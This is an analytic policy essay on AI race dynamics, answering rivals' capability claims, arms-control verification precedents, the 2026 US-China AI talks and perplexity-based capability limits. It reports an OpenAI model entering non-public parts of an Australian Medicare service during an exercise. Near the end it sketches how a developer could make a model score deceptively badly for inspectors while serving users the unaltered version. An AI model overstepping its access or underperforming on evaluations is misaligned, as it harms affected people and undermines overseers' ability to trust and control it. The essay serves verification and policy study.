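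That was six weeks after Perón spoke, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. Soviet participants later told a story in which an official rushed into the office of Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet bomb programme, with a magazine report about Richter and asked why the Argentines were ahead. Perón's false claim seems to have made two programmes start a little earlier than they otherwise would have.

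### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear its plan for "fifth generation" computers. These machines would reason from stored knowledge, making up to a billion logical inferences a second, understand speech, and translate between languages. The ministry set this as a goal for about ten years later and did not claim to have built anything, but foreign readers often took the plan as a forecast. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry.

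Japan spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million, over a little more than a decade. The responses together cost far more:

| Response | Money | What came before the Japanese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alvey Programme, Britain, 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government | Little. The government formed the committee that designed it after a British delegation returned from Tokyo |
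| Strategic Computing, US Defense Department, 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Officials already wanted more money for computing research |
| MCC, a research consortium of American companies, 1983 | Tens of millions of dollars a year from its members | Its founder had long argued for joint research |
| ESPRIT, European Community, 1984 | About 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half of it public | Brussels had been working on a programme with the largest electronics firms since about 1980 |

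Britain's programme is the best example of a response that Japan caused. In Washington and Brussels, the Japanese plan mostly gave officials a good argument for programmes they already favoured. In their history of Strategic Computing, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how useful the Japanese threat was in Congress.

Japan's researchers built working parallel computers, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little demand for the parallel ones, and the ministry eventually gave the software away. The American programme did not produce thinking machines either, but it paid for useful work on parallel computing. No one appears to have cut corners on safety, so it was a race only in that governments spent more and sooner.

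### The week of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded on Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Nobody in the Chinese government had claimed anything. Investors and politicians were reacting to a company's product and to a cost figure it had published a month earlier with its limits stated.

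Several policies that people associate with R1 came too early for it to have caused them. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day of the release, as he had promised during his campaign. On January 21, the day after the release, he hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Companies need more than a day to arrange that much money.

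Bans on DeepSeek's app are easy to trace. Texas barred it from state devices on January 31, Australia barred it from federal government devices on February 4, and members of Congress introduced a similar bill that week. Within days of the crash, American officials were discussing the limits on Nvidia's H20 chip that took effect in April. The Biden administration had already considered such limits, so R1 probably strengthened an existing case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and encouraged American companies to release open-weight ones. Both look like responses to DeepSeek.

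Xi Jinping met technology executives in Beijing on February 17, including DeepSeek's founder. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that his earlier worries about advanced chips had eased. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. So R1's success encouraged a new claim about chips, which Washington could then cite to justify tighter controls.

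Investors reasoned that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within weeks, and the biggest American companies kept or raised their spending plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic explained that companies put the savings from more efficient methods into training smarter models.

Others concluded that export controls had failed. CSIS finds some merit in this because the October 2022 rules had a gap. They limited both a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and for about a year could legally sell the resulting chips to China in huge numbers. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. R1 was therefore evidence about one flawed set of rules, which Washington had replaced more than a year before R1's release.

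### Races against nobody

In some of the most expensive races, only one side was competing. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale. By late 1944 Allied intelligence knew that Germany had no serious bomb project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. In 1947 Albert Einstein told Newsweek that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

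In a 2022 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn policymakers against announcing new arms races. In both cases, Americans raced against an opponent who was barely competing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look naive and haste look patriotic. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one government's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another.

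In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to China. He found little evidence that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence or sought a decisive advantage from it, and said that Chinese policy focused mostly on using AI throughout the economy. The adoption targets in the "AI Plus" policy fit this account.

DeepSeek has pursued artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, since its founding in 2023, so some Chinese companies are certainly trying to build it. China is also spending heavily, and partly in secret, on chipmaking tools. A government could do that just to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, but the factories would also be useful for pursuing superintelligence. An American analyst can reasonably say that China is racing to make its own chips and that the evidence for a state race to superintelligence is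 weak.

Dismissing a true claim also does harm. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave his own satellite programme low priority, and Sputnik took Washington by surprise. In the first week after DeepSeek published its R1 paper, some American commentators called the results a Chinese "psyop", or propaganda operation. CSIS calls this false. Any laboratory that had believed the commentators would have lost months.

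The two errors do not always do equal harm. If Washington responds to a false claim by funding more research, it may waste money, but it may also get a fusion programme. If it responds by skipping safety tests, it takes a needless risk, and the tests would be just as necessary if the claim were true. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A convincing false report of such a release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its protections.

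### Fear of being too late

The worst response to a claim is an attack. A government might strike while it still could if it believed that its rival was about to build superintelligence and would then be able to disarm or dominate it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the same fear might lead foreign governments to develop their own systems recklessly to keep up. They may also treat a company's claims as the state's. The paper quotes research showing that Chinese military writers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American power. The Chinese government could therefore read an American laboratory's optimistic forecast as a statement of national intent.

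Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. History offers some support for the lower estimates. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They decided against it despite having good intelligence about a hostile state and overwhelming superiority, and China tested its bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States or China could if its data centres were attacked.

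Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the fear to argue against racing at all. They accept two assumptions that people who want the United States to race usually make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

If the advantage is decisive, rivals will see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might try to stop it with a limited cyber or conventional attack, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. A country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the technology, it could hide the project, or its rivals thought they could win. The first contradicts the assumption, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third means that victory is uncertain.

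The advantage would also have to arrive very fast, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. But developers are most likely to lose control of a system when its ability jumps suddenly, and a system able to defeat a great power's army could threaten its owner too. Even if the developers kept control, whoever commanded the system would have enough power at home to endanger democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers joint restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. A government's best choice depends heavily on that preference. Suppose it values joint restraint at 0, a race by both sides at −50, and restraint while its rival races at −100. If it values racing alone at −10, because of the dangers just described, it should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below one in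 six. If it values racing alone at +10, it should race whatever its rival does.

The argument will therefore not persuade an official who thinks that American engineers could control a superintelligence and that the rival would not dare attack. It is strongest against someone who believes in a decisive advantage but has not considered how the rival would respond.

A rival's claims matter a great deal to a government that does accept the ranking. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the other side is racing, and then that side's leader announces that superintelligence is near. If the announcement raises its estimate to 20 percent, the government should start racing. It would do so even if the leader was only trying to impress investors or voters, because it has no way to check.

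## Answer the claim and turn it into terms that can be verified

A government can answer a rival's announcement by racing, but this is usually the most expensive response. It can also ignore the claim, ask about it privately, request a demonstration or expose it as false.

Suppose a Chinese ministry says, "We have trained a frontier model on domestic chips." In July 2026, specialists at an AI conference in Shanghai put Huawei's processors about two generations behind the best foreign ones, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The specialists also said that Chinese companies still did most frontier training on recent Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. An American official would therefore start by giving the claim a low probability, but not one close to zero, since Meituan and China Telecom had already reported large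 training runs on Chinese chips.

### Five answers

An example with invented costs shows why a government should usually check a claim before responding to it. Suppose that matching the claim with a crash programme costs 30, failing to respond to a true claim costs 100, and a reliable check costs 2. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected cost is 100*p* for ignoring it, 30 for matching it at once, and 2 + 30*p* for checking first and matching only if it is true. Checking has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 3 and 93 percent. If delay raises the cost of checking to 20, that range shrinks to between 29 and 33 percent. An official should therefore ask how much harm a few months' delay would do before skipping the check.

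| Answer | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The claim is very unlikely, or would change no decision if true | Missing real progress |
| Ask privately | The claim is uncertain, and a leader has staked his reputation on it | The question shows the rival what you cannot see |
| Request a demonstration | The claim is uncertain, and a true one would be cheap to show | The speaker may refuse only to protect a secret |
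| Expose | The claim is very probably false, and others are acting on it | You may reveal how you know |
| Match | The claim is very probably true, and waiting would be costly | You may start a race |

How to answer also depends on how firmly the claim binds the speaker. A city government that has exaggerated a machine's abilities can let the subject drop, so foreigners lose little by ignoring the claim. If a president has promised success by a certain date, a public demand for proof makes any retreat more embarrassing, and he may spend more to make the claim come true. Asking privately lets him scale it back quietly. A false claim backed by a large state budget may become true within a few years, so an analyst should keep checking it even after rejecting it.

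Private talks can be informative even when the other side is evasive. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can likewise learn from American questions.

Exposing a bluff is hard to undo. Gilpatric rebutted the Soviet missile claims without saying how he knew, but losing the bluff may have made putting missiles in Cuba more attractive to Khrushchev. A government that wants to stop third parties from acting on a false claim can sometimes publish the missing evidence, such as a chip's yield, without accusing anyone of lying.

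A government can match a rival's claim without copying the claimed capability. If the rival claims to have a model that breaks into computers, the government can patch its own systems faster, which would help even if the claim was false.

### Official figures at the negotiating table

In a negotiation, a wrong figure can change how much each side gives up. In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. NATO wanted each alliance to cut to 700,000 ground troops. In June 1976 the Pact gave its own troop total for the first time, about 155,000 below NATO's estimate.

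| Ground troops in the area | By the Pact's count | By NATO's count |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | 805,000 | about 960,000 |
| Pact cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | about 260,000 |
| NATO cut needed, from about 790,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The two alliances would make nearly equal cuts by the Pact's count, but by NATO's count the Pact would have to cut almost three times as many troops as NATO. Neither side could accept the other's number without conceding the main point of the negotiation. Some of the gap may have come from counting rules, since one army may use soldiers for jobs that another gives to civilians. NATO asked for more detailed figures but never got enough to find out where the two counts differed.

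In December 1985 NATO offered to set the dispute aside, begin with small cuts and settle the numbers through inspections. The two sides could not agree on the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Each state had to list them unit by unit, so inspectors could visit a base and check the list against what was there.

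The Soviet Union had been more forthcoming about long-range nuclear weapons. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ended in 1972, negotiators relied on American figures for Soviet forces. For SALT II, the United States insisted that each government supply figures for its own forces. When the Soviets agreed, their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly remarked that this had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

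In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The SALT II treaty would have required it to cut that total to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but the United States never ratified the treaty. The declared figures settled what counted as a launcher and gave both sides an agreed starting point for measuring later changes, though they revealed little because American satellites could already count silos and submarines.

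Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators based their counting rule on flight tests, which they could observe. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying several. The rule overcounted some missiles but avoided disputes that nobody could settle.

North Korea's plutonium figures failed a physical test. In May 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. A bomb needs several kilograms. To check this, inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories abroad.

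The laboratories could date the plutonium separation because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium, half of it in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, 9 percent after two and 14 percent after three. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and the waste did not match the plutonium it had declared.

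This proved that the declaration was wrong but did not show how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What an inspection gives away

A state may refuse an inspection even though it has told the truth. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring which reveals enough to prove a state's compliance can also help a rival attack or outcompete that state. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

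An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let *x* be the chance that inspectors catch a state that cheats. The state gains 30 if its cheating goes unnoticed and loses 20 if it is caught, so inspections deter cheating only if *x* is at least 0.6. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the state and complete inspection would expose secrets worth 25. If exposure rises in proportion to *x*, the state will accept any *x* up to 0.8, and a deal is possible. If the secrets are worth 40, it will accept *x* only up to 0.5, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

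Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct weapons inspectors in Iraq even when he had no weapons to hide, because inspections could reveal how his bodyguards worked and communicated. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings.

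Negotiators can sometimes design a check that reveals only the fact in dispute. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. They could measure what came out and X-ray part of a missile, which let them tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without seeing the production line.

The same trade-off affects how to read a refusal. A developer that has already published a model's weights reveals almost nothing more by letting a rival test it. If an honest developer would refuse such a test 5 percent of the time and a dishonest one 80 percent, a refusal should lower the estimated probability that the developer is honest from 50 percent to 6 percent. Records of the chips used in training are more sensitive, because serial numbers and invoices can reveal suppliers whom Washington would sanction. If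 honest developers would refuse to show those records 60 percent of the time and dishonest ones 95 percent, a refusal should lower the same 50 percent estimate only to 39 percent.

### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun work on such arrangements before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls their May 2024 meeting in Geneva a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

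The new talks grew out of trade diplomacy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the September discussions within consultations on economic and trade issues. Berkowitz reported that Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel. The Washington summit then produced the dialogue and the channel, set out in two national texts with different wording. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy observed in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. That remained true after the texts appeared, because neither government had signed the other's version.

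The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results. A signed memorandum would be a firmer commitment than the AI texts. On September 28 ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue, while insisting on a central role for the United Nations (Xinhua).

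On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list the subject. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would require an alert or what should happen after one. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

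Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能 (superintelligence), while Xi speaks of 人工智能 (AI). Neither report mentions the dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions. Xinhua also reports that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could cover AI.

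Bessent gave two versions of the news about military decisions the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", meaning AI. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne. A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work. Beijing probably does not object to the principle, which resembles the Lima statement and Xi's own words. But an American negotiator who relies on the agreement will need a Chinese text.

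By December 5, neither government appeared to have published an account of the exchange promised for November, unless they counted the Shenzhen summit itself as that exchange. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts should check whether any text from that meeting names a contact office and defines an incident.

A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether the incident was serious enough for an alert. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that Canberra did not learn of it until September. If companies take that long to report an incident,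 a direct line between governments cannot deliver the prompt warnings Bessent described.

Graylin recommends starting with a shared vocabulary for incidents, a standard form for reports and agreed thresholds. He cites as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules and signals when their ships met. Neither navy had to reveal what its ships could do, so the agreement largely avoided the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Graylin also expects Chinese officials to respond better to proposals about criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons than to ones about AI escaping human control.

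### One claim as a declaration

The ministry's sentence contains several claims, and a declaration should list them separately so that each can pass or fail alone.

| Words in the claim | What the ministry would declare | Evidence supplied | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" | The company that did the training and the official who vouches for it | A signed statement | None |
| "a frontier model" | A score within an agreed distance of a named foreign model's on a given date | The weights, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them | 3 points on 1,000 new questions |
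| "have trained" | All pre-training and post-training, with dates, number of chips and total computing | Saved copies of the model from each stage, and electricity records | 10 percent on total computing |
| "on domestic chips" | Who designed the chips, who made the dies and who made the memory, on separate lines | A full list of the chips, from which inspectors pick some to open | None for the origin of the parts |

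The last row matters because a company could truthfully call a chip domestic under one definition but not under another. Huawei's 910C was designed in China, but a teardown of one found a Taiwanese die and South Korean memory.

Inspectors could rule out some declarations by arithmetic alone. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of Huawei's newest processors would need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3's. Huawei's Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips, so one system would need about 300 days. If the ministry declared that it had done a run of that size on one system in two months, inspectors would know before visiting that something was missing.

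**Testing the score.** Neither government would trust a test that the other had written alone. Each could write 500 questions and give the other a digital fingerprint of them before receiving the model's weights, so that any later change would be detected. A third country acceptable to both could run the test and report the two halves separately. If the model did much better on the Chinese half than on the American half, both sides would see how far the result depended on who wrote the questions.

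The margin of error to allow depends on the number of questions. Suppose the ministry declares a score of 60 percent, and the claim passes if the model scores at least 57 percent. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true score is 60 percent would fail about 3 percent of the time, and one whose true score is 54 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time. With only 100 questions, each mistake would happen about 27 percent of the time.

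**Testing the training.** *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer save copies of its model throughout training. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Suppose the developer divided the run into 1,000 stretches and did a tenth of them on foreign chips. If repeating one of those always exposes it, 30 repeats have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. For a run as large as K3's, though, the 30 repeats would occupy about 1,500 chips for seven weeks.

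The method is more reliable for checking that the training happened as described than for identifying which chips were used. Different makes of chip round numbers slightly differently, so the results of a stretch of training on Nvidia chips should drift from those of a repeat on Huawei chips. Both governments would first need to test this on training runs whose hardware they already knew. Repeating stretches of training would also expose the developer's data and methods, so a joint team could do it on the company's premises and report only whether each stretch matched.

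**Testing the chips.** If one processor in 20 contained foreign dies, opening 50 at random would give inspectors a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. But they can only sample the chips on the list. To look for hidden Nvidia chips, they would need the electricity records and access to the rest of the data centre, which the developer would resist most.

If a test result does not match the declaration, the first step should be a confidential question with a deadline. SALT had a commission for such questions, and in 1973 the Americans used it to ask about Soviet silos that looked like extra missile launchers. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence supported that answer. If the ministry could not explain the mismatch, the third country would repeat the test. If the model failed again, the ministry would withdraw that line of the declaration, and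 either government could say so publicly. A low score would lead the ministry to withdraw the "frontier" claim but not the "domestic chips" claim. The IAEA had not agreed on any such steps with North Korea, and the dispute over North Korea's declaration became a crisis within ten months.

Beijing would need a reason to accept all this. If the claim were true, a verified declaration would be Beijing's best evidence that export controls had failed. Beijing could also ask for something in return. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. He suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies on conditions, since Washington could put them back. He acknowledges that sceptics would say this gives away real capability in return for goodwill. His Chinese contacts doubted whether the United States would keep its word.

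### A yardstick for limits

The word "frontier" needs an agreed measure, and so would any limit on how capable AI may become. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits on November 30, 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

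Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability for each next token. If *p₁* to *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

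This helps verification because inspectors can use text written after the model was trained, nobody has to judge the answers, and the result is one number. Anyone could measure DeepSeek's or Moonshot's published models. Closed American models would be harder to check because the companies would have to let an inspector see the probabilities.

On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected to the metric in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

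The first objection is strong. Models learn to predict text in pre-training, but much of their skill at long tasks comes from later training and from tools. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could work on a program for a day without help. The third objection follows from the first, because a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its model with methods the limit does not cover.

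A ministry that claims a frontier model wants a good score, but a company close to a limit has a reason to make its model score badly. If the company altered the model to report half its true probability for every correct token and spread the rest over wrong ones, its perplexity would double, for example from 2 to 4. The company could hide this from users by serving them the unaltered version. Inspectors would have to test the weights that customers use. They would also have to test a copy saved before reinforcement learning, because that training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

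The proposal also needs an estimate of human performance. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess English text letter by letter. He estimated that each letter carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, a perplexity of about 1.5 to 2.5. A limit set relative to human ability would be subject to the same uncertainty. Laboratories would also have to measure perplexity per letter, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

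A declaration could still include perplexity alongside scores on tasks like those CAISI uses. A developer that held down its perplexity while its task scores rose would then have to explain the difference.
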